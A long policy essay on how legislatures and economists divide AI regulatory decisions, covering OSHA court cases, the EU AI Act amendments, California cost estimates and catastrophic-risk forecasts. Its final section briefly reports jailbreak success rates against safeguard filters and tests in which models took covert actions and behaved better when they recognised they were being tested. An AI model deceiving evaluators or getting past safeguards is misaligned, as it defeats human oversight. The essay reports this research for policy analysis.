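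In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI without restricting it much yet. Governments would hire experts, require developers to report information, protect whistleblowers, develop tests, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Building this capacity takes years, so a government that starts only once the danger is obvious may be too late. Winter and Bullock criticise the precautionary principle for giving little guidance on what to regulate, and reliance on the market for leaving out harms to national security and society at large.

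Their plan could be worth its cost even if it is very unlikely to prevent a disaster. A testing centre that costs $100 million a year for ten years breaks even if it raises the chance of averting a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. But Winter and Bullock go too far in saying that virtually anything that even marginally improves the odds is worth its cost. Governments have many other ways to spend money on AI, and skilled testers could do other valuable work. The burden on companies may also be more than "negligible" if testing becomes mandatory and delays releases. Officials also need a trigger for using the capacity they build, such as a test result agreed in advance, and choosing the trigger means choosing a risk limit.

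### Whether a limit hides a price

The disproportion factor raises the price put on preventing a death but does not remove it. With a factor of 10, HSE's figure of £1,336,800 for a death becomes about £13.4 million, and an owner may refuse a measure that costs more than that per death prevented.

The upper limit is harder to interpret. If a factory exposes each of 100 neighbours to a 1 in 5,000 chance of death a year, twice the British limit for the public, closing it would prevent an average of 0.02 deaths a year. That would cost £2.5 billion per death prevented if the factory earns £50 million a year, but £50 million per death if it earns £1 million a year.

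An economist can object that the regulator has still set a price, and an erratic one. The same £2.5 billion could save far more people elsewhere. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of explicit values for preventing deaths because they make decisions more consistent, and expects them to increase safety work in some areas and reduce it in others. A limit can also stop regulators from noticing better uses of money. HSE says that when it considers railway safety investments, it can't ask whether the money would do more good in the health service, because that is for the government to decide.

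A defender of limits can answer that the varying figure shows how a limit differs from a price. At a fixed price of £100 million per death prevented, the danger to the neighbours would count as a cost of £2 million a year, so the factory earning £50 million could stay open and the factory earning £1 million would have to close. Under the limit, neither factory may go on exposing its neighbours to that risk, however profitable it is.

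This answer explains how a limit works once it exists, but someone still had to choose 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100,000. Cost probably influenced the choice. HSE acknowledges that limits differ between industries and that people may accept some hazards more readily than others. The limit for workers is ten times higher than the one for the public, which is hard to explain without considering what workers get in return and what stricter protection would cost. A legislature setting a limit for AI would surely ask which models each proposed limit would keep off the market.

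So setting a limit still requires comparing costs with lives, but legislators can do it once, in public, before they know which company will gain. If a developer then builds a model worth $1 trillion that exceeds the limit, it has to persuade the legislature to change the limit for everyone and can't argue that the profits justify an exception.

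## Which questions about AI law are political and which are economic

After a legislature sets a limit, the officials who apply it may want to weigh the costs again. Two US Supreme Court cases about factory air, decided in 1980 and 1981, depended on whether officials were allowed to do this. Sagoff used both cases to argue that not all political questions are economic. The judges also had to decide how much was left for economists to do, and AI law now raises the same question.

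### Benzene and cotton dust

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the US Secretary of Labor sets limits on poisons at work. The Secretary must choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", even after a working lifetime of exposure. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which does this work on the Secretary's behalf, cut the limit for benzene, a chemical in fuels and solvents, from 10 parts per million of air to 1.

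Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about the danger at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a cause of cancer is safe, and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet. By its own figures, the new limit would cost $266 million in equipment, plus about $200 million in the first year and $34 million in each later year. It would lower the exposure of 35,000 workers. An industry witness estimated that it would prevent at most two deaths every six years. On that estimate, the recurring cost alone would be about $102 million per death prevented, in 1970s dollars. OSHA rejected the estimate and held that nobody could measure the benefits precisely.

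The Supreme Court sent the rule back. Justice Stevens reasoned in the leading opinion of *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes people to a significant risk, and OSHA had never found that 10 parts per million posed one. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The witness's estimate works out at about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, so OSHA might have passed this test if it had tried to meet it. Stevens left open whether OSHA also had to compare costs with benefits, but Justice Powell, who agreed with the result, thought that it did.

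The Court answered that question a year later, in a case about cotton dust. Mill workers who breathe the dust can get byssinosis, or brown lung, which can be severely disabling. This time OSHA had good evidence. Under the limit the industry proposed for yarn-making, 500 micrograms per cubic metre, about 25 percent of workers would have at least a mild form of the disease. Under OSHA's limit of 200, about 13 percent would. A union wanted a limit of 100, but OSHA concluded that the mills lacked the technology to reach it. OSHA put the cost of the whole rule at $656.5 million, and the textile companies argued that the agency had to show a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefits.

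The companies lost five to three. In *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, Justice Brennan (1981) relied on the dictionary definition of "feasible" as capable of being done. He reasoned that by choosing that word, Congress had put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable, so OSHA would be overruling Congress if it struck a balance of its own. Brennan added that when Congress wants an agency to compare costs and benefits, it says so in the statute, as it did in 1936 for flood-control projects. By then the Reagan administration had ordered agencies to support major new rules with cost-benefit analysis, but the Court refused OSHA's own request to return the cotton dust rule for further study.

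### The work left for economists

The cotton dust ruling supports the principle that a legislature may set the goal and the means may then be chosen on economic grounds. It doesn't allow anyone to ignore costs. OSHA still had to find out whether the cotton industry could afford the rule, and it relied on a consultant's study of a stricter version costing $2.7 billion. The consultant expected higher prices to reduce the use of cotton yarn by 1.68 percent. Some firms would have trouble raising the money, but nothing suggested a serious threat to the industry. Cost therefore limited how strict the rule could be, even though nobody compared it with the value of protecting workers' lungs.

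Brennan also suggested that the law might require cost-effectiveness analysis, to limit wasteful means. If one respirator protects a worker as well as five, OSHA might not be able to require five, even if the mills could afford them.

The companies had a better argument about priorities. They warned that without any balancing, OSHA could spend limited resources on one hazard while neglecting worse ones. Brennan answered that this objection belonged to other parts of the Act, such as the section on which standards to write first, and he expressed no view on what those parts required. In the benzene case, the government had already conceded that the section on which standards to write first called for some cost-benefit analysis. So an agency that can't consider whether clean air is worth the money may still be able to consider whether to deal with cotton dust before benzene. An AI regulator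 with 50 inspectors would also have to choose which hazards to deal with first.

The principle works only if the legislature decided. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented, thought Congress had avoided the decision. In his view, the words "to the extent feasible" hid a disagreement about whether OSHA should weigh costs, and Congress would not have passed a bill if it had been forced to choose. He may have been wrong about the 1970 Act, since a duty to do everything achievable is demanding and fairly clear, but vague language does often hide the fact that a legislature has not decided.

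*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible. For example, a hiring system often can't both select the same share of applicants from two groups and wrongly reject the same share of qualified applicants from each. A legislature that requires fairness without choosing a definition leaves a political decision to engineers. A cost estimate can't settle that decision, because different people count as wronged under each definition.

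### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both political and economic decisions. It bans some practices, imposes duties on high-risk systems, and sets lighter duties for others. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026, before most of the high-risk duties began to apply.

| Provision | Example | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | Scoring people by their social behaviour | February 2025 | Unchanged |
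| Two added bans | Making intimate images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Ranking job applicants | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | A safety component in a machine | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-made content | A hidden watermark in a picture | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

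According to the Act's preamble, the original bans exist because the practices contradict European values such as human dignity, freedom and equality. A company can't defend a social scoring system by showing that its benefits exceed its harms. But lawmakers did weigh some benefits when they drafted the bans. Employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. A court or independent authority must normally approve each police use as necessary and proportionate, so it still weighs benefits against harms, but only for the purposes legislators chose.

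Economic analysis came earlier for high-risk systems. Before proposing the law in 2021, the European Commission estimated compliance costs and compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI. It chose to concentrate the duties on high-risk uses, partly because it judged that duties there would do the most good for the money.

The duties resemble the American law of 1970. Developers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design, and any remaining risk must be "acceptable". The first requirement gives a regulator something to check, but the second is open to Rehnquist's complaint because the developer makes the first judgement about what is acceptable to people it will never meet. Part of the goal remains unsettled until a standard or a court defines "acceptable".

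### Why the EU postponed some duties and added a ban

Lawmakers justified the two halves of the 2026 amendments with different kinds of reasons. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendments through the European Parliament, defended the new bans as a way to act against AI systems that compromise fundamental rights or human dignity. The bans cover "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI-made child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) says they apply from 2 December.

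The case for postponing the high-risk duties was economic. ComplexDiscovery reported that Arba Kokalari, who led the work alongside McNamara, presented simplification as a way to keep technology companies in Europe and building there. The European Commission likewise linked the changes to competitiveness in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), while promising to maintain the Act's benefits for safety and fundamental rights. Businesses had a more practical worry because, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties were about to start without enough technical standards and guidelines to show firms how to comply.

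Missing standards and competitiveness are reasons for different policies. If standards are missing, a firm that complies early may have to redo the work, so waiting saves money without changing the goal. That justifies a delay until the standards are available. Competitiveness could equally justify another delay in 2027, or dropping the duties altogether, so anyone who accepts it has begun to question the goal. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* takes the narrower view that the extensions do not change the substance of the Act and give companies, especially small ones, time to prepare.

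Even a delay that changes only when the rules take effect leaves people without their protection. For an extra 16 months, a job applicant rejected by a faulty system will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws. When OSHA faced a similar problem, it gave cotton mills four years to install ventilation and other controls but made them provide respirators in the meantime. European lawmakers could have kept the duties that cost little to meet and need no technical standard, such as telling applicants that a high-risk system is helping to judge them, and postponed the rest.

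The delay respects the division of labour in the cotton dust case, because the legislature that imposed the duties also postponed them. If a national regulator had suspended them on its own after finding that the costs exceeded the benefits, it would have done what Brennan said OSHA could not do.

A law's legal basis is a poor guide to which of its questions are political. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rests on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows common rules for the single market, so a ban that its supporters defend in the name of dignity depends on a power over trade. Lawmakers' stated reasons are more informative, and they can affect how the law works. The amendments come with 47 recitals, which explain why each change was made. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that recitals don't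 bind anyone, but courts read the articles in their light.

### Revenue lines in American state laws

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Some laws aimed at the most advanced models, such as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, set a safety duty but exempt smaller firms by revenue. California's 2025 law on advanced models reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

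The economic case for a revenue threshold is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a written safety plan, the staff to run it and a yearly review cost $5 million. That is 1 percent of revenue for a firm at California's $500 million threshold, but half the revenue of a firm that takes in $10 million. If small firms also build weaker models, exempting them saves a lot of money and gives up little safety.

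That second condition may not hold. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and a new company with billions of dollars from investors can train a powerful model before it has sold anything. If that model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer's low sales would not protect the victims. A revenue threshold therefore combines an economic judgement, that compliance costs weigh more on small firms, with a political one, that the public should accept whatever risk those firms create. Legislators who debate only compliance costs may make the political judgement without noticing.

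In 1970, Congress held small employers to the same safety duties as large ones but let them apply for government loans to pay for compliance. A Senate report explained that the duties had to be general because many employers could not afford to invest in safety and stay competitive unless their rivals had to invest too. A state could take a similar approach to AI by using a model's abilities to decide whether the law applies, and by offering small developers free testing. This would cost the state money, but protection would not depend on the size of the company that caused the danger.

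The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it leaves far more to the companies. A company that signed and later finds an outside auditor too expensive can weigh that cost against the benefit to itself, and no court will rule that Congress already made that tradeoff. The accord may still improve safety if the companies keep to it, but it hasn't settled how much risk the public should bear, because no legislature set its goal.

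### What voters choose when they compare policies

Polls offer some evidence of what people want as citizens. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. In most questions, respondents chose between two policies. The institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, designed and ran the survey itself using opt-in online panels. It published the full wording of the questions and gave a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

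| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

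These answers are more like votes than purchases, since respondents said what the government should do, not what they would pay for. The margins are too wide for sampling error to explain, and Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed. But the wording made regulation more appealing. The standards option was described as a way to stop AI from being used to make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option left responsibility for illegal acts with users. The ban was also described as lasting only until research proved the systems safe.

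Support for a ban on local data centres depended heavily on the alternative. The ban won 57 percent support against data centres with no AI rules, but only 38 percent against data centres with safety rules. Many people who seemed to want a ban apparently wanted to avoid having no rules, which a legislator who saw only the first figure would miss.

The institute's best-known result, that 86 percent want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, is weaker evidence because respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement, without giving anything up. Some questions in the survey mentioned slower innovation as a drawback, but none specified how much slower. The survey therefore can't show how many of the 65 percent who want required review would still want it if it delayed a new cancer drug by six months. The poll supports the claim that most voters want binding safety rules,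 but it is much less informative about how strict those rules should be. It is also less clear that voters under 35 favour required review, since 50 percent of them supported it.

### A sorting rule with four questions

The cases so far suggest a way to decide which choices a legislature should make on their merits and which it can leave to a calculation. Four questions do most of the work:

- Is a right at stake?
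- Do the people at risk consent?
- Is the harm reversible?
- Has the law already settled the goal?

In practice, the first question is whether the law has already settled the goal. If it has, analysts can look for the cheapest way to achieve it. If it hasn't, the question is political when a right is at stake, when people at risk have not consented, or when the harm would be permanent. Elected legislators should then decide, and they should consider cost estimates without being bound by them. If none of these conditions holds, analysts can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide.

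| Measure | Right at stake? | Consent? | Reversible? | Goal settled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-made intimate images | Yes | No | Hardly, since copies spread | Not before the ban | Political |
| Duty to have an outside safety audit | Yes, if failures could kill | No | No, if people die | Only if the law sets a target | Depends on the target |
| Form for reporting incidents | No | No new risk | Yes | Yes, once reports are required | Economic |
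| Size of a safety research budget | Yes, if it affects lethal risks | No | Perhaps not | No | Political |
| Division of that budget | As above | As above | As above | Yes, once the legislature has voted | Economic |

The easiest case is the ban on fake intimate images of people who have not consented. Nearly all American states have one, and few legislators would ask about the apps' revenue before voting. Election deepfakes are harder because there are rights on both sides. Federal courts blocked laws against them in Hawaii and California because the laws might also have discouraged parody and satire, which the Constitution protects. The rule correctly classifies this question as political, but it doesn't determine which right should prevail.

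The audit duty shows why a definite target matters. Suppose developers commit ten serious breaches of their safety plans each year. Outside audits would find six of them for $20 million, and surprise government inspections would find five for $5 million. If the law requires regulators to find at least half, inspections are the better choice. If it requires as much detection as the industry can afford, audits are better than inspections, and using both may be better still. If it sets no target, someone must decide whether finding one more breach is worth another $15 million. That is the original question of how much safety to buy, and it remains even if the audit is called a means.

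Changing a reporting form is an economic question only if developers still have to report everything the legislature wanted to know. Officials can compare a two-page form with a twenty-page one by the time each takes and the information it produces, and they can correct a bad choice the following year. But if they dropped the question about models that resist being shut down, they would be narrowing the duty to report, which is a political decision.

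Cost-benefit analysis can help a lot in deciding the size of the research budget, so the result for that budget may seem odd. Members of Congress deciding how much to give CAISI should want an estimate of what more money would achieve. But they may also decide to spend more than the estimate supports, because the people who would die in a catastrophe never agreed to the risk.

### Where the rule is too broad

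The rule's main weakness is that it sends too much to the legislature. Almost every AI system affects privacy, speech or equal treatment, and bystanders rarely consent to anything. Stevens's test could remedy this by limiting the first three questions to significant risks. A one-in-a-billion chance of harm would then go to ordinary analysis, even if it affected someone's rights.

Someone must still decide which risks count as significant. In the benzene case, Chief Justice Burger called this a policy judgement for the Secretary of Labor, so the agency makes part of the political decision. For many AI risks, nobody can yet say whether the chance is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a billion. Stevens didn't require OSHA to be certain or to wait for deaths, and he allowed it to use cautious assumptions supported by reputable scientific opinion. If AI experts disagree too widely to give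 a regulator that support, the legislature should decide whether to treat the risk as significant, because the choice then depends mostly on how much caution the public wants.

People should count as having consented to a risk only when they know the danger and have a reasonable way to avoid it. Congress protected cotton workers even though they had chosen to work in the mills, and someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service without reading them has agreed to even less.

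### The objection that the goal needs a price first

An economist can object that a legislature that sets a goal without knowing its cost has made an uninformed decision, because whether a goal is worth pursuing depends on what people must give up for it. A legislator might gladly require a test for every new model if it costs $50 million a year, but oppose it at $50 billion. If economists are asked to find the cheapest way to meet the goal only after it is set, even that way may turn out to be too expensive.

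The cotton dust case gives this objection some support. Justice Stewart dissented without deciding whether OSHA needed a cost-benefit test. He wrote that everyone agreed the rule had to be affordable, and that nobody can judge that without a fairly clear idea of the cost. OSHA had taken its main figure from an industry study of a less strict limit. It argued that the study's estimates were too high, then treated them as reliable for the stricter rule. The majority accepted this, partly because the industry had withheld better data. If Stewart was right, OSHA failed at the limited economic task that Congress had left it.

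Legislators can know about costs without letting a calculation decide for them. In the debates of 1970, Senator Ralph Yarborough acknowledged that consumers would pay for safer workplaces through higher prices, and argued that they should. The Senate also had figures showing that workplace deaths and disabilities wasted more than $1.5 billion a year in wages and cost the economy an estimated $8 billion. Congress therefore voted with some knowledge of both the costs and the benefits, and it could change the law later. In 1973 Senator Lawton Chiles proposed making the Secretary consider the ratio of costs to benefits for each new standard, but the Act still had no such requirement when the Court ruled.

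This reply is convincing about the general goal but weaker about its applications. Congress knew in 1970 that safety would be expensive, but it had no figures for benzene. Powell pointed out that thousands of toxic substances pose risks that someone could fairly call significant. A law requiring AI developers to reduce every significant risk as far as feasible would have the same problem, and its costs would be harder to foresee because the technology changes so fast. Legislators can reduce the problem by asking for cost estimates before they vote and requiring regulators to report when a rule costs far more than expected. The regulator would still have to enforce the rule, and the legislature could decide whether to change it.

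Legislators need more information for some measures than for others. A legislator who would ban nudification apps whether compliance costs €1 million or €1 billion can vote without a precise figure. Deciding whether to hold back every new model for a month requires a much better idea of what people would lose in that month, because the losses could include lives.

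## How good the available estimates of costs and benefits are

Legislators can usually get an estimate of what an AI rule will cost before they vote. The estimate may be wrong by a factor of several, but critics can check how analysts calculated it. Estimates of benefits are much worse. California's official estimate depends on a cybercrime forecast that is very hard to believe, and nobody has measured how much any safety measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

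### California's estimate of costs

California's privacy agency began writing rules in 2023 on cybersecurity audits, assessments of privacy risk, and automated decisions such as software that screens job applicants. State law requires an economic assessment of any rule with an impact above $50 million. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), economists at a Berkeley consultancy and at California State University, Sacramento, prepared the assessment of these rules, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*.

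They multiplied hours by wages by the number of firms. For automated decisions, they assumed that a software developer paid $91.14 an hour would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days, which comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per firm. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law would be affected, so they tried 25, 50 and 100 percent and averaged the results, which gave a first-year cost of $835 million. With about $2 billion for audits and smaller sums for the other rules, the total was $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years.

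The economists took wages from official statistics, but they took the hours for audits and risk assessments from conversations with people in the industry, and based the hours for automated decisions on their own understanding of the rules. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, objected that the total covers only wages and payments to contractors. It leaves out the effects of changes in firms' or customers' behaviour. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the broader argument that the long-run cost of AI regulation includes products that nobody ever develops. That cost is real, but Cato gives no figure for it.

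In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says he thinks the official figures are too low. He objects to averaging the three scenarios, because a rule meant for every business should have a top estimate that assumes every business complies. He also points out that many small firms would hire contractors, who charge $148 an hour for cybersecurity advice, whereas the assessment assumes $56.40 an hour for work on risk assessments.

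Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For automated decisions, Claude and Grok gave between 450 and 730 hours in the first year, compared with the official estimate of 240 to 360, while ChatGPT gave 80 to 300. For later years, all three gave higher cost estimates than the state did. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic", and the chatbots' answers are weak evidence because they had no records of how long compliance had taken at any firm, and two chatbots trained on similar text may agree without either being right.

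His dollar totals also seem to be about ten times too high. He says the official inputs imply a ten-year cost of $18 billion to $28 billion for the automated-decision rules alone. But the state's figures are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, which add up to between $2.0 billion and $3.1 billion even without discounting.

### What changed when California cut the rules back

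The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules in May 2025, and its board adopted them 5–0 on 24 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The agency then revised the estimates.

| Estimate | 2024 draft | 2025 final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
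| Benefit over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Benefit in the first year | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Benefit in the tenth year | $66.3 billion | $111 billion |
| Firms subject to the automated-decision rules | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |

Some of the fall in cost is real. The automated-decision rules now cover only systems that replace or nearly replace human judgement in significant decisions. The agency thinks 10 percent of businesses use such systems, and it also expects audits to take 25 percent fewer hours.

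But part of the saving comes from a change in accounting. The 2024 assessment assumed that firms already using a recognised security framework would save 30 percent on audits, and that only a tenth of the smaller firms used one. In 2025 the agency applied the 30 percent saving to every firm, reasoning that existing law already requires reasonable security and so all of them should be using a framework. Applied to the 2024 figures, this change alone lowers the first-year cost of audits from $2.05 billion to $1.52 billion. No firm has less work to do, and firms that had been ignoring the older law will still have to pay for it.

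The estimated benefit rose by half even though the rules became weaker. The agency says benefits will keep growing once the rules are fully in force. A simpler explanation is that the ten-year period now runs from 2028 to 2037 instead of 2027 to 2036. Dropping the old first year and adding the new last one would raise the 2024 total from $186 billion to about $295 billion with no change in the rules. The final figure is lower than $295 billion, so phasing in the audits probably reduced the estimated benefit, but the change of dates more than offset the reduction.

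The California Privacy Protection Agency's final *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost of a less strict alternative at $7.8 billion, more than the $4.8 billion for the rules themselves, and the benefit of a stricter alternative at only $186 billion. The agency seems to have updated the figures for its own rules but not for the alternatives. That makes the comparison useless for deciding whether the rules should be stricter or weaker, which is the purpose of marginal analysis.

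### Where the $186 billion came from

Behnke and colleagues counted only one benefit, which was fewer losses from seven kinds of cybercrime, including ransomware and identity theft. They projected that Californians would report $2.4 billion of such losses in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036. They assumed that victims report only a fifth of losses and that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of the total. For 2036, this gives

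$$\frac{\$105.2 \text{ billion}}{0.2} \times 0.126 \approx \$66.3 \text{ billion}$$

The projection implies that cybercrime will cost California $526 billion in 2036, about an eighth of the state's 2024 output. The figure is probably so high because of how the economists calculated growth. They divided the total percentage rise since 2016 by the number of years, and they must then have compounded the result, because a 44-fold increase in nine years isn't possible otherwise. If losses grew eightfold in seven years, for example, this method would give a growth rate of 100 percent a year, when the true compound rate is about 35 percent. Over the next nine years, 100 percent growth would multiply losses by 512, and 35 percent growth by about 14.

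The 12.6 percent is also doubtful. It comes from an IBM survey in which organisations that broke many security rules had data breaches costing 12.6 percent more than average. Those organisations may have been careless in other ways that an audit would not fix, and organisations that already follow the rules have less to gain from one.

If losses stayed at their 2027 level, the draft rules would have produced about $15 billion in benefits over ten years for $9.7 billion in costs. They would still pass a cost-benefit test, but not if they prevented less than about 8 percent of losses instead of 12.6 percent. So the rules may well be worthwhile, but the official ratio of benefits to costs, which rose from 19 to 58 between the two versions, does not indicate how worthwhile they are.

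The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the assessment's method but asked why the rules would eventually raise statewide investment by nearly 36 percent. It also noticed that the assessment's percentages implied state revenues of roughly $2 trillion, many times the real figure. The department did not question the cybercrime forecast in its letter.

The rules on automated decisions, the part of the package most concerned with AI, had an estimated cost but accounted for none of the $186 billion in estimated benefits. Behnke and colleagues had no data on what people would gain from less discrimination or from being able to opt out, so they described those benefits in words.

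### The estimates for the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 supporting study, written by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, put the cost of complying with the AI Act at 17 percent of investment in AI, as DataGuidance reported. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used the Commission's work to produce the estimate in the title of his paper, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He also predicted that investment in AI would fall by almost 20 percent and that a smaller firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

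CEPS (2021) replied that Mueller had misused its numbers. It had estimated that a new quality management system, a set of procedures for checking and documenting a product, would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is about €400,000, but only a firm with no such system would pay it all. Mueller counted this cost, while Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI already have these systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller's estimate could be accurate for a start-up with no quality system, and the Commission's for a medical device company that has had one for years.

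The other disagreement was about how many systems the law would treat as high-risk. The Commission assumed 10 percent. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* that the definition was too broad for the share to be that low, and asked the Parliament to commission a substitute assessment. If compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of high-risk systems and nothing to the rest, it adds 1.7 percent to all AI spending when 10 percent of that spending is on high-risk systems, and 6.8 percent when 40 percent is. The total cost therefore depends at least as much on how the law defines high-risk as on the cost of compliance for each system.

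Later figures haven't settled the matter. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article, cites a German industry association's 2025 estimate of €300,000 a year, two-thirds of it for certification. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecasts savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a package of digital laws, not just the AI Act.

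### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

No one can yet compare these forecasts with what firms actually paid. The main EU duties now start in December 2027, and Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies to use the time to audit their systems and prepare documents, so some spending has presumably begun. In California, firms must submit their first risk assessments from April 2028, and the first audits are due between 2028 and 2030, according to Mondaq. The European Commission warned that delays in setting standards and appointing national authorities could raise the cost significantly.

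Past regulations in other fields offer some guidance. In a 2000 paper, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. But for the American environmental and workplace agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too low about as often as too high. The totals were too high largely because the rules achieved less than expected, which suggests that forecasts of benefits were too high as well.

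### How far estimates of catastrophic risk vary

Analysts have no crime reports from which to extrapolate the gravest dangers, so they ask people to estimate probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, debated the risks to humanity. The survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Jones cites, dates from October 2023.

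| Group | When asked | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, asked about loss of control | October 2023 | The same outcome, with no time limit | 10% |

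A measure that removed one-hundredth of the risk would be worth $380 to each American on the superforecasters' estimate and $10,000 on the highest estimate, at $10 million per statistical life and without discounting. Part of this gap comes from differences in the questions, since permanent disempowerment includes outcomes that people survive. The answers also predate today's systems, so they are poor evidence of what the same people believe now.

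Debate does not seem to close the gap. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had a small group of people who were worried about AI and a group of sceptics, all well informed, discuss the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 percent among the worried and about 0.1 percent among the sceptics. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so these figures don't show how opinion is distributed more widely.

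### From the size of a risk to the effect of a measure

Jones's 1 percent benchmark, or any other figure for the risk, tells a funder how much there is to gain. To value a particular measure, the funder also needs to know what fraction of the risk it removes:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{risk} \times \text{fraction removed} \times \text{value of what is at stake}$$

People who give higher estimates of the risk may expect safety work to remove a smaller share of it. Someone might put the risk at 20 percent because they think AI is extremely hard to control, and so expect a testing programme to remove only a thousandth of the risk, or 0.02 percentage points. Someone else might put it at 0.4 percent because they think ordinary engineering works well, and so expect the same programme to remove a tenth, or 0.04 points. The second person then has twice as much reason to fund the programme. Multiplying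 the average estimate of the risk by the average estimate of the programme's effect would hide this relationship.

Researchers can measure the effects of safeguards in tests. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that filters trained to catch dangerous requests and answers had cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while adding about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model. That is a large benefit for a known amount of extra computing, although Anthropic was testing its own product. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 89 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban a user who keeps trying, so the protection may be much better than this, but the test result alone doesn't show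 whether it is.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that extra training had lowered one model's rate of covert actions in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. They also found that models sometimes recognised the tests and behaved better when they did, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that do alignment research, covered ten target failures and involved 28 human researchers. A study that names specific failures and includes human researchers for comparison can measure how often a failure occurs before and after a fix, and what the fix costs. These measurements are very useful for deciding whether to spend the next dollar on agents or on people, and they don't require knowing the risk of catastrophe.

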